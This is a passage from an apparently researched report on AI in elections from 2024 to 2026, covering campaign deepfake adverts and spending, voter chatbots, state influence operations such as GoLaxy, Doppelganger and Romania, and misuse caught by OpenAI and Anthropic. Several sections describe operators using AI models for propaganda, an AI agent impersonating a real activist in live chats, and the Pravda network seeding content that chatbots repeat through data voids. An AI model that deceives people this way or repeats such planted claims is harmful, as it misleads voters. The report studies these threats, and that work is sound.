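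None of the experiments described here took place inside a real election campaign, and none had AI argue both sides to the same person. Lin and colleagues showed that chatbots for opposing candidates can each sway the people they talk to, but a voter who heard both might end up with the view she started with. If the number of claims matters most, she might instead side with whichever chatbot made more of them. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters. One of them could test the effect by offering its chatbot to a random half of its contact list and surveying the whole list just before the election, including people who never replied to the chatbot.

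## What AI did in election campaigns from 2024 to 2026

Campaigns were slow to adopt AI and have used it mainly to make adverts and speed up office work. According to PolitiFact (2026), an American fact-checking organisation, campaigns were wary of AI in 2024, and people who spread misinformation that year relied mostly on older methods, such as real pictures with false captions. In 2026, national party committees were paying to show voters fake footage of their opponents.

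### What campaigns use it for

Campaigns mostly use AI for work that voters never see. The American Prospect describes programs that draft fundraising emails and texts, collect data on possible donors and compile dossiers on opponents. Tech for Campaigns, a group that supports progressive candidates, claims that using AI cut the time the group spent drafting fundraising messages in 2024 by a third. Push Digital Group, which works for Republicans, uses AI to produce hundreds of variants of an advert and to help choose who sees them. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, a majority of members said their firms already used AI regularly.

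Campaigns also use AI to find out what voters think. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports the growing popularity of EyesOver, a program that scans millions of social media sites a day for changes in public mood. One Republican strategist who uses it called it "crazy accurate", but that is an opinion, not a test result. In simulated polling, a campaign describes a voter to a language model, for instance a retired nurse in Ohio who voted for Trump in 2024, and asks the model to answer as she would. Thousands of such answers cost very little, but they draw only on text written before the model's training ended and on whatever the campaign adds. They can't show how real nurses reacted to last night's debate unless the campaign supplies that information, which is usually what it wants to find out.

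Much of this work lowers costs without making any message more persuasive. A party that drafts its emails a third faster can send more of them or spend the time on something else. Both sides can use the same tools, although the two American parties have invested differently. Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund with a strong interest in AI, has invested $50 million since 2017, according to The American Prospect, while its Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, has announced one investment of $50,000 since 2022. Republicans have led in advertising, the most visible use of AI.

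### The 2026 midterm adverts

The best figures on AI advertising come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks American political adverts. It published its first count of AI adverts in May 2026, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) updated the count in September, and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported the October count. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* gives the final total, at least $187 million.

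| Counted up to | Adverts | Spending | Republican share of adverts | Republican share of spending | Adverts without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | not given | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | 73% |
| Election (3 November) | 289 | $187 million | 82% | about 90% | most |

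The last row is less certain than the others. Its figures of 289 adverts and 82% are second-hand, from HeadTopics' *AI Political Ads Fail in 2024 Midterms as Voters Reject Dystopian Narratives*, a news aggregator's page that gives the wrong year for the election. They do fit the other reports. The same page puts Republican spending at about $169 million, which is 90% of $187 million, and UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*, which relays a report by the broadcaster CNBC, gives "nearly 300" adverts. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, instead attributes 90% of the adverts to Republican-affiliated groups, apparently confusing adverts with spending. Democratic sponsors paid for about 13% of the adverts.

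The spending figures estimate what sponsors paid to show the adverts, and they count an advert in full even if AI supplied only a few seconds of it. Rogelberg notes that the uses range from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness, so the $187 million is not a measure of spending on deepfakes. Campaigns & Elections' *Political Ad Spending Expected to Hit Nearly $11 Billion in 2026* (2025) gives a forecast of $10.8 billion for all political advertising in the two-year election cycle. AI adverts would make up less than 2% of that.

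The same researchers found less than $50,000 of spending on AI adverts in 2024, so the recorded total grew more than 3,000-fold. The growth was certainly large, but the multiple is unreliable because the project described its AI tracking as new in May 2026 and may have missed more of the spending in 2024.

Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes the gap between the parties to Republican voters' more favorable view of AI. Republican campaigns were also following the White House, which posts AI-made videos that praise Trump and mock his critics. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), a Reuters report, found that the Democrats' national committees had not done the same, although Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, often used deepfakes to taunt Trump.

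### Telling whether an advert used AI

No test reliably shows whether a video was made with AI. The Wesleyan researchers looked for adverts with an AI disclaimer, followed reports from the press and from the advertising tracker AdImpact, and had their own coders flag suspicious footage for the team to confirm. The Texas Tribune (2026) examined an advert showing the Republican candidate Wesley Hunt in a polling place. Because detection software makes mistakes, its reporters also relied on visible signs, including blurred signage, an oddly folded flag, unnatural movements and a picture that was too polished.

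This method finds some adverts more easily than others. Reporters are more likely to cover an AI-made video of a senator saying something absurd than an AI-made shot of a wheat field. If Democrats used AI mainly for background footage, the count would exaggerate the gap between the parties.

The disclosure figures have a similar weakness. Adverts with a disclaimer are easy to find, so nearly all the adverts that researchers miss are unlabelled, and the true share without a disclaimer is probably higher than 73%. The rise from 52% in May may reflect the order in which coders found the adverts rather than campaigns becoming less candid. The coders had only just begun work in May, and most of the adverts they have found since then would be ones without a disclaimer.

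As the software improves, the visual clues will disappear. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NHPR that by 2028 viewers "will not be able to tell the difference". A count like Wesleyan's would then depend almost entirely on sponsors who admit to using AI.

### Real words, invented words and satire

The most controversial adverts faked footage of opponents speaking. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading out his old social media posts. PolitiFact confirmed that the footage was fake but the posts were real. The committee defended the video as "James Talarico's own words", but it also showed him smiling and adding "So true. So true" to a line about white men and terrorism. The committee had invented this apparent pride in remarks he had made years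 earlier. The words "AI generated" appeared in small type in a corner.

In Georgia, the campaign of Republican Mike Collins made a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff and also invented his words. It had him say, while talking about farmers, that he had "only seen a farm on Instagram". Days later, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked whether the campaign would commit to not using deepfakes that fabricate opponents' words to mislead voters, and the campaign said yes.

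Other sponsors called their videos satire. In the Texas Republican primary, Attorney General Ken Paxton used a video of his opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Cornyn's campaign replied with an AI-made video of Paxton driving a convertible with two women captioned as his mistresses. Viewers probably did not take either scene for real footage. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), many states are more lenient towards obvious satire, so sponsors have a reason to claim it. When New York Democrats asked officials to investigate a Republican campaign's unlabelled AI advert, the Republican said it was satire.

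An advert can mislead viewers even when they know its footage is fake. Someone who knows that Cornyn never danced with Crockett may still believe the narrator's claim that the two are secretly allied. Ridout makes the same point about misinformation in AI adverts generally, and Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University who studies deepfakes, told Reuters that disclaimers do not seem to stop false adverts from persuading people. In this report's terms, the dance is closer to ordinary political exaggeration, and the invented Ossoff quotation is deception if viewers believe it.

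Voters make a similar distinction. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) cites an AAPC Foundation survey in which 73% of respondents found AI-made images or video in political adverts unacceptable, and 95% objected to a video in which an opponent says something he never said. Talarico tried to benefit from these objections. His own adverts ended with the line "Made by humans, not A.I.", according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

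### Whether the adverts worked

After the election, news reports concluded that the adverts had failed. Many of the Republicans who used them lost, including Paxton, who lost to Talarico, and Bruce Blakeman, who ran for governor of New York. Blakeman's campaign had shown the incumbent, Kathy Hochul, promoting a "political delusion pill". NHPR quoted the Democratic strategist Basil Smikle, who thought the adverts had not been pivotal, partly because they were absurd, and the Republican strategist Steinhauser, who could remember none of them.

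The losses are weak evidence that AI adverts don't help candidates. Republicans bought about nine tenths of the AI advertising in a year when their party did badly, so most of the adverts would have backed losing candidates in close races even if every advert had helped. Adverts that cut a candidate's losing margin from six points to four would have helped without changing the result. The candidates who used AI most boldly may also have been the most likely to lose. The American Prospect notes that challengers with little chance against an incumbent have the most to gain from a tool that attracts attention.

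Wins are also weak evidence that AI helps candidates. Paxton beat Cornyn in the primary after running the dancing video, but Cornyn had run an AI advert too. In 2024 Jason Palmer, an almost unknown Democrat, campaigned heavily with AI avatars of himself and beat President Biden in American Samoa, but fewer than a hundred people voted there.

Professionals' opinions don't help much either. Earlier in the campaign, the strategists and experts whom Reuters interviewed thought the adverts were effective. The main change between those interviews and the ones NHPR published in November was the election result, and nobody had run an experiment in the meantime.

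Advertisers on internet-connected televisions can send different adverts to different households, so a campaign could compare AI and filmed adverts by experiment. It could randomly assign households to see an AI advert, a filmed advert with the same script, or neither, then survey all three groups. Public records show who voted, though not for whom, so researchers could check turnout directly. A survey would need about 80,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.7 percentage points, the average that Coppock and colleagues found for a campaign advert in 2016. If the AI version had half the effect of the filmed one, detecting the difference between them would take about 320,000 people in each group.

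Without an experiment, the best evidence would come from comparing Republicans who ran AI adverts with Republicans who did not, in districts that had voted alike in previous elections. If both groups fell equally far behind the party's earlier results, the adverts probably made little difference. The comparison would account for a bad year for the party, but not for the possibility that desperate candidates were more likely to use AI.

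An AI advert could also be worth buying even if it persuaded less than a filmed one. Fred Davis, who makes campaign adverts, estimates that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK. Suppose a campaign has $3 million for an advert with such a scene. Filming the scene would leave $1 million to show the advert, while generating it would leave $2.8 million. If votes gained rose in proportion to viewings, the AI advert would need only a little more than a third of the filmed advert's effect per viewing to gain as many votes. The advantage is normally smaller, because repeated viewings add less and less and few adverts contain a scene that expensive.

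A study by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, as reported by UA.News, suggested that AI adverts probably do more to mobilise supporters or raise money than to change anyone's choice of candidate. Winning votes may therefore not have been their main purpose. An absurd video can succeed by making loyal Republicans laugh and donate, even if it persuades nobody.

### Conversations with voters

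Chatbots did better than adverts in the experiments, but documented cases of campaigns using them to talk to voters are rare. The American Prospect credits Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, with the first use of a conversational AI robocaller, in 2023. Unlike an ordinary robocall, which plays a recording, hers could answer questions about the candidate and carry on a dialogue. The magazine treats the call as one of several publicity stunts and gives no measure of its effect on voters. Daniels lost her party's primary, but that shows little about whether the robocaller worked, just as Paxton's defeat shows little about whether his adverts did.

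Campaigns can now do the same by text message, and the companies that sell the service have a financial stake in the results. A vendor's case study can be misleading even if its numbers are accurate. Suppose an AI texts 100,000 people and 5,000 reply, and 80% of those who reply go on to vote, compared with 60% of the others. The vendor could present this as an increase of 20 percentage points, but most people who answer political texts were going to vote anyway.

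Comparing the whole list with a random control group avoids this error. If the chatbot really raised turnout from 77% to 80% among those who replied, it gained 150 votes from 100,000 texts, which is 0.15 percentage points across the whole list. Detecting a rise that small reliably would take about 1.7 million people in each group, and a campaign for a state court or a seat in Congress may not have that many voters to text. A case study of one such race therefore can't establish an effect of this size, and one that reports a large effect should explain how the comparison group was chosen.

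Campaigns have other reasons to be cautious about AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people considered campaign outreach less acceptable when it used AI, and a chatbot can embarrass a campaign by inventing a candidate's position in writing. In October 2024, two outsiders running against the Virginia congressman Don Beyer debated an AI version of him because he had declined to attend.

### Ireland and the Netherlands

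Elections outside the United States have produced clearer cases of deception, along with the same difficulty in judging its effect.

In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a video on Facebook imitated a news bulletin by the national broadcaster, RTÉ. AI copies of well-known journalists reported that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, was withdrawing, and an AI copy of Connolly confirmed it. The fake was aimed at turnout, since supporters who believed it would have had no reason to vote for her. Connolly denounced the video, Meta removed it, and she won with about 63% of first-preference votes. The video is very unlikely to have changed the result given that margin, but it could have done harm in a close race.

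The Netherlands voted the same month. Dutch journalists found that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom were behind a Facebook page that had been posting AI-made images of Frans Timmermans, leader of the joint Labour and Green list. Some commenters under the images had threatened to kill Timmermans, and Wilders apologised to him. Wilders's party fell from 37 seats to 26, but Timmermans's list also lost five, so the results don't show whether the images worked or backfired.

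These cases also show that detecting a fake does not reveal who is behind it. Irish viewers could learn within hours that the bulletin was false because Connolly could deny it. Dutch voters could know that the Timmermans images were AI-made without knowing who was posting them. American campaign adverts have to name their sponsors, but people running a Facebook page can pose as ordinary supporters until somebody investigates.

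### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Deepfakes can also help politicians who have been filmed doing something embarrassing. Once voters know that AI can fabricate footage, these politicians can claim that real footage is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend.

In August 2024, after Kamala Harris spoke to a crowd of thousands at an airport near Detroit, Donald Trump wrote on social media that nobody had been there and that she had "A.I.'d" a picture of the crowd. News agencies had photographed the crowd and many of the people in it had filmed it, so reporters could refute him the same day. It would be much harder to refute a politician who claimed that a single secret recording was AI-generated, because there would be no other footage to check it against.

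The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read his claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back more support than silence or an apology when participants had read about the scandal, but it barely worked when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so the claim may work better against video today.

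The 2026 adverts may have made such denials easier to believe. Axios reports that people increasingly assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise, and Ridout fears that voters will decide to believe nothing. In a University of California San Diego survey cited by NHPR, 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. Republicans, whose side had paid for most of the AI adverts, were more concerned (66%) than Democrats (58%).

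## Covert influence operations run by states

Covert influence operations hide their sponsors, so outsiders learn about them from leaked files, criminal cases and companies that catch operators using their software. These sources reveal a fair amount about what operators produce but much less about who sees it, and they rarely show whether it changed anyone's mind.

### What AI changes at each stage

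Operators usually start by collecting data on their audience. Before language models, they could already copy millions of public posts, but people had to read them. A model can translate the posts and sort them by place, topic and political leaning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, an Iranian unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

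An operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to build profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament and of prominent journalists. Such profiles help an operator decide whom to approach. They may do less to make the message persuasive, since tailoring an argument to the listener never increased persuasion by more than one point in the British experiments by Hackenburg's group.

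AI probably helps these operations most with writing. Ohlberg notes in *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) that Chinese operators lack skilled staff who know foreign languages well. Bad translation also used to give operators away. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank whose website called Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call them the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light. The people promoting the site used ChatGPT for their social media posts and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

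AI can give a fake persona a face, a biography and a consistent voice, and can reply to strangers. It doesn't solve the older problem of keeping fake accounts open on platforms that look for them.

Finally, operators have to measure results, or at least report them. The Russian group described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) used ChatGPT mainly to draft internal reports. Operators can easily count posts and views, but they would need a survey with a control group to learn whether readers changed their minds. Contractors have little reason to run one, because a poor result could lose them future work.

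### GoLaxy: what the firm offered and what it did

Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University study documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that was a spin-off from an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein found the 399 pages in April 2025 through a link from a colleague, and the university has since published them. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them. Most of the documents have no date, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

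GoLaxy's main product was a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. According to *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (The Online Citizen, 2026), which summarises an analysis by the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab, the system would follow political events, pick out people worth targeting, write material in different styles for different audiences, and publish it through hundreds of automated accounts. GoLaxy's database on Taiwan held 170 detailed files on politicians, about 23 million household registration records (roughly one for every inhabitant), and each party's "attitude toward China". The firm's listed clients included the Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan.

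The evidence of actual use is narrower. In Hong Kong in 2020, GoLaxy searched about 180,000 Twitter accounts to identify some 3,000 key people and then, according to the Times, spread posts that played down opposition to the new national security law. It also used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, apparently with little effect. Before Taiwan's election of January 2024, it tracked 634,448 items of online content for a single weekly report and recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. The Times could not establish whether GoPro generated or distributed any propaganda automatically. The Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing opposes, kept the presidency but lost its majority in parliament. Former officials and experts disagree about whether the Chinese effort had any effect.

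GoLaxy planned to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 key people in each group. It also planned at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hoklo and English. Taipei Times (2025) cites a Japanese newspaper's report that the documents also indicate propaganda aimed at Taiwan's 2026 local elections and 2028 presidential election.

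Based on the documents, Goldstein and Benson wrote in the Times that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational". The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes tailored AI personas used in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Vanderbilt University (2025) says more cautiously that the firm "apparently deployed" such campaigns.

Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* repeats an allegation that GoLaxy built personas with tools including a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and used them against critics of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law and before Taiwan's 2024 election. Axios could not verify the documents behind the allegation, and DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, after both campaigns. GoLaxy may have run fake accounts in both places, but the Hong Kong campaign came two years before ChatGPT and can't have used personas like those the researchers fear.

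Doublethink Lab tied only four social media accounts to GoLaxy with confidence. Ohlberg reports that the accounts researchers found were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. She adds that GoLaxy was short of money and struggled to create personas on Facebook. She places the firm in a large industry that developed by monitoring public opinion inside China for local governments, police forces, universities and hospitals. These customers can have criticism deleted in China but not on Western platforms.

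Accounts of GoLaxy's American data also conflict. The Times describes profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, and The Online Citizen data on all members of the 117th Congress. One of them may have misread the number 117. American officials told the Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

GoLaxy denies doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections and calls itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise", but it removed references to its national security work from its website after the Times contacted it. Former American officials said that spy agencies had information confirming its partnerships with Chinese intelligence. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, considers the firm very important but doubts that it can do everything it claims, telling the Times that "information operations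 are harder than they sound".

### Doppelganger

Doppelganger is a Russian operation that copied the websites of real newspapers, including Der Spiegel, Le Monde and The Guardian, and filled the copies with invented articles against Ukraine and its allies. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organisation, exposed it in 2022. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains that it said the operation used, and named Russian companies, including the Social Design Agency, working under the direction of the Kremlin.

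The operation began before ChatGPT, and its main tactic, cloning newspaper websites, did not need AI. Its operators later used AI for parts of the work. The Justice Department said they had made some of their advertisements with AI tools, and in May 2024 OpenAI reported that they had used its models to write comments in several languages and translate articles.

Files leaked from the Social Design Agency in 2024 show that output figures can be misleading. The agency claimed to have produced almost 34 million comments in the first four months of that year. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who studied the files, concluded that the agency exaggerated its success to its funders and presented Western alarm about Doppelganger as proof that the campaign worked. Exposure thus helped the agency keep its budget, whether or not the campaign changed the minds of German or French readers.

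### The Pravda network and the chatbots

The Pravda network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels on hundreds of websites in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Yet its English-language site drew only about a thousand visitors a month, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The large output and small readership fit the suspicion that the network writes for AI assistants, which might repeat its claims to users.

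An assistant could come to repeat the network's claims in two ways. It could absorb them during training, so that they shape its answers even when it looks nothing up. Or it could find them in a web search because few other pages discuss the subject. Researchers call this lack of other pages a data void. If somebody asks about an invented weapons laboratory in a small Ukrainian town, newspapers will have written nothing about it, and the only matching pages may be the network's own.

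In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that 33% of their answers repeated the claims. It presented each claim as a neutral question, a leading question and a request from somebody who wanted to spread the falsehood. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure for four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was doubtful. Most of these references came up where reliable coverage was scarce, so the researchers concluded that such gaps, known as data voids, explained the references better than successful manipulation of the models.

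The two audits used different questions, which may account for much of the gap. Neither shows what the models learned in training. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions with web search switched off, and by comparing models trained before and after the network began to publish heavily. The remedy depends on the answer, because a company can block known sites from its search tool within a day but can't easily remove a claim that a model has already learned. Both audits tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle these sites better or worse.

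The 5% figure would still be useful to Moscow if it applied to ordinary questions, because assistants have so many users. But the researchers chose questions about the network's main subjects, which most people never ask about.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate friendly to Russia, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote, though most polls had put him in single digits. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

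The court acted after the president declassified intelligence reports on Georgescu's rise on TikTok. The reports described about 25,000 accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and about $381,000 that one user had paid to people promoting Georgescu. The agencies compared the campaign with Russian operations in neighbouring countries, but the published files did not prove that Russia had directed it. Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said it had never intended to help him.

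The court's ruling referred to the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" in the campaign. The declassified files describe coordinated accounts and paid influencers whose content TikTok's recommendation system promoted. They do not show that AI wrote the messages or ran the accounts. The recommendation system is a kind of AI, but it belonged to the platform. Romania is therefore weak evidence of what generative AI can do in an election, although people often cite it for that purpose.

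Nobody has shown how many votes the TikTok campaign moved. Many Romanians were angry at the established parties, and George Simion, another nationalist, won the first round of the repeat election in May 2025 after the authorities barred Georgescu. Simion then lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. The largest documented effect is the annulment itself, which left many voters distrustful of the courts.

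### What OpenAI and Anthropic caught

AI companies can see an operation while its organisers are still writing the material. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the operations they find on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which runs from One to Six. A Category One operation stayed in one community on one platform. By Category Four, an operation has reached mainstream media, and Category Six involves a policy response or a call for violence. The scale measures how far material spread, not whether it persuaded anyone.

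| Operation | What it made | Where it got to | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run research centre in Latin America | Research by local staff, forged leaks, scripts for recordings | Traditional media; once fuelled tension between Ukraine and Poland | Five | OpenAI |
| Iranian fake journalists | Almost 100 articles under seven invented names | About a dozen small and medium outlets | Four | OpenAI |
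| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four | Anthropic |
| Fake think tank run from Russia | Social media posts, a "sovereignty index" | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Three (lower end) | OpenAI |
| Iranian propaganda offices | Manuals, personas, posts in six languages | Several platforms, including channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Three | Anthropic |
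| Operation linked to UAE officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts, ghost-written UN testimony | Several platforms; no confirmed effect on policy | Three | Anthropic |

The Russian research centre went further than any other operation OpenAI had disrupted, though AI writing contributed little to this. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre presented itself as a specialist in India's relations with Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They produced much of its published material themselves. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI's finding that both the Russian and Iranian groups got material into traditional media, and that OpenAI's models had generated only part of it.

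Anthropic also found in its nine cases that most of the content drew little or no real engagement and that the widest audiences came through state broadcasters. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write pro-Russian items for a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had founded, to score employees' articles and to recommend whom to dismiss. Staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to edit copy. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. A Telegram post that matched his Claude output had about 2,000 views, while other operators' text went out on television.

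Some of these operations published a great deal but reached few readers. A French advertising agency that sold influence to clients published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic placed it in Category Two. View counts can also be faked. A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics let users set how many artificial views an account should receive, and one user requested a million views for the prime minister.

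A rough calculation suggests that the fake think tank's Telegram channels would have gained few votes. Its operators made logos for a dozen channels aimed at five countries. If each had 20,000 followers, all real people and none following two channels, the total would be 240,000. If the posts moved votes by 0.7 percentage points, as an average American campaign advert did in Coppock's experiments, they would gain about 1,700 votes across all five countries. That estimate is probably generous, because people who follow such a channel are likely to agree with it already.

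These reports also leave a lot out. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases and can no longer see an operation once the material leaves its platform. Neither company can monitor operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes Chinese "cyber special operations" that used such models. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the user behind that case, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. One of the user's status reports mentioned 300 operators in a single province, which suggests that AI had not yet replaced human staff.

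Such accounts can also be used to silence people. Ohlberg points out that even crude networks can do this by reporting a dissident's posts in bulk or flooding a discussion at a sensitive moment. These operations can succeed without persuading anyone, so low engagement figures are a poor guide to the harm they do.

### Whether anyone has found an AI swarm

Nobody has publicly documented a fully autonomous AI swarm running an influence operation at scale. Schroeder and colleagues use "swarm" only for systems whose agents adapt and divide the work among themselves, which excludes a thousand fake accounts that one person controls from a dashboard.

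The case in Anthropic's report closest to an autonomous influence operation was run by people linked to an exiled opposition movement, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, not by a state. They shared an AI agent platform with long-term memory files, which let it keep producing material without a person directing each session. The agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. But people supplied the doctrine and chose the targets, a committee approved content, and managers reviewed it. In Bangladesh, a single operator automated nearly every step of a fake news operation aimed at rural voters, but his software worked through fixed batches and did not adapt to its audience.

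An undetected swarm remains possible. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware reduced the time and cost of writing political posts for invented personas, though nobody has tested these in a real campaign. They also cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. This is evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but it does not show that the propaganda persuaded more people.

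### Foreign operations and the 2026 midterms

The foreign operations that companies exposed before the American midterms were small. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China. One posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and addressed audiences in several countries. OpenAI put this activity in Category One, and most posts had little or no observable engagement. OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it needs data centres. It acknowledges that the operators attached themselves to a real public debate. The think tank run from Russia also had Telegram channels for American readers.

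None of these reports shows a foreign operation changing a midterm result. The absence of larger operations from the reports is weaker evidence that none took place than it would have been in 2024, because the Trump administration has since dismantled the government teams that warned the public about foreign campaigns. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, which Tisler (2026) wrote for the Brennan Center in September, relies on threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors. He says these offer only "a glimpse" of the new tactics.

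OpenAI and Anthropic increased their monitoring shortly before the vote. Myers, in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*, reports that OpenAI opened an election centre on 29 October, where staff worked around the clock to examine prompts that its systems had flagged, and that Anthropic set up a similar team for the first time. Operations that used either company's models in the last days of the campaign might not appear in a threat report until later, and operations that used downloaded models might never appear in one.

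## How governments in office and AI companies could tilt elections

A government in office already runs the election and holds records on every voter, and an AI company's products already answer questions from millions of people. Either could tilt a result without using fake accounts, whereas foreign operators have to hide who they are and often struggle to find readers.

### Officials who run the election

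Election offices have to remove from the voter rolls people who have died or moved away. Software compares lists faster than clerks do, but it can mistake eligible voters for ineligible ones. Suppose a state has 5 million registered voters, 500 of them ineligible, and its software wrongly flags one eligible voter in a thousand. It will flag about 5,000 eligible voters and at most 500 ineligible ones. If half of those 5,000 fail to clear their names in time, and 70% of that half would have voted for the opposition, the margin shifts by 1,000 votes toward the government's candidate. If the errors fall equally on both sides, the margin stays the same, but 2,500 people lose their vote.

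In 2025 Texas officials ran their list of more than 18 million voters through a federal citizenship database and flagged 2,724 people as possible noncitizens. County officials found that some of them had already proved their citizenship. This was database matching, which doesn't need AI. According to The American Prospect, conservative activists in Georgia and Florida used a program called EagleAI to challenge registrations in bulk, though its creator later denied that it uses AI. Such checks are ordinary administration if officials apply them to everyone, long before the vote, and each person has a fair chance to object. They tilt the result if a party chooses which neighbourhoods to check or if letters to flagged voters go out too late to answer.

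The effect of districting software depends on who sets its goal. Mexico's electoral institute has long used optimisation software to search for maps with equal populations and compact shapes, and the parties can propose changes. A mapmaker could use the same kind of search to win seats. For example, if 225 of 500 voters support the governing party, they could be split across five districts of 100 voters, with 55 in each of four districts and five in the last. The party would then win 80% of the seats with 45% of the vote. Texas Republicans needed only ordinary mapping software and past election results when they redrew their congressional map in 2025 in an effort to gain five seats. AI might add little beyond finding lopsided maps that are easier to defend in court.

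AI matters more for watching opponents, because people can't look through millions of pictures. In November 2020, two months before Uganda's presidential election, police used facial recognition cameras to find people who had protested against the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine, and said they had arrested more than 800 suspects. In 2023 Russia's communications regulator launched Oculus, a system that scans images and video for banned material, including calls to unauthorised protests. Such tools favour the government when officials use them against people for opposing it, though police may reasonably use cameras to catch looters, and regulators may reasonably remove child abuse images. Nobody has measured how many votes either system affected, and a persuasion experiment would miss supporters who stay at home out of fear without changing their minds.

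Governments also publicise their work, which is normal if they do it openly and on public business. Venezuelan state television went further in 2023, when it broadcast AI avatars that appeared to be English-speaking news presenters and praised the country's economy. The White House posts its AI videos under its own name. The problem there is more the use of a public office for party advertising than deception. The American Prospect expects years of such posts to desensitise voters to AI in politics.

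### How an assistant's answers take shape

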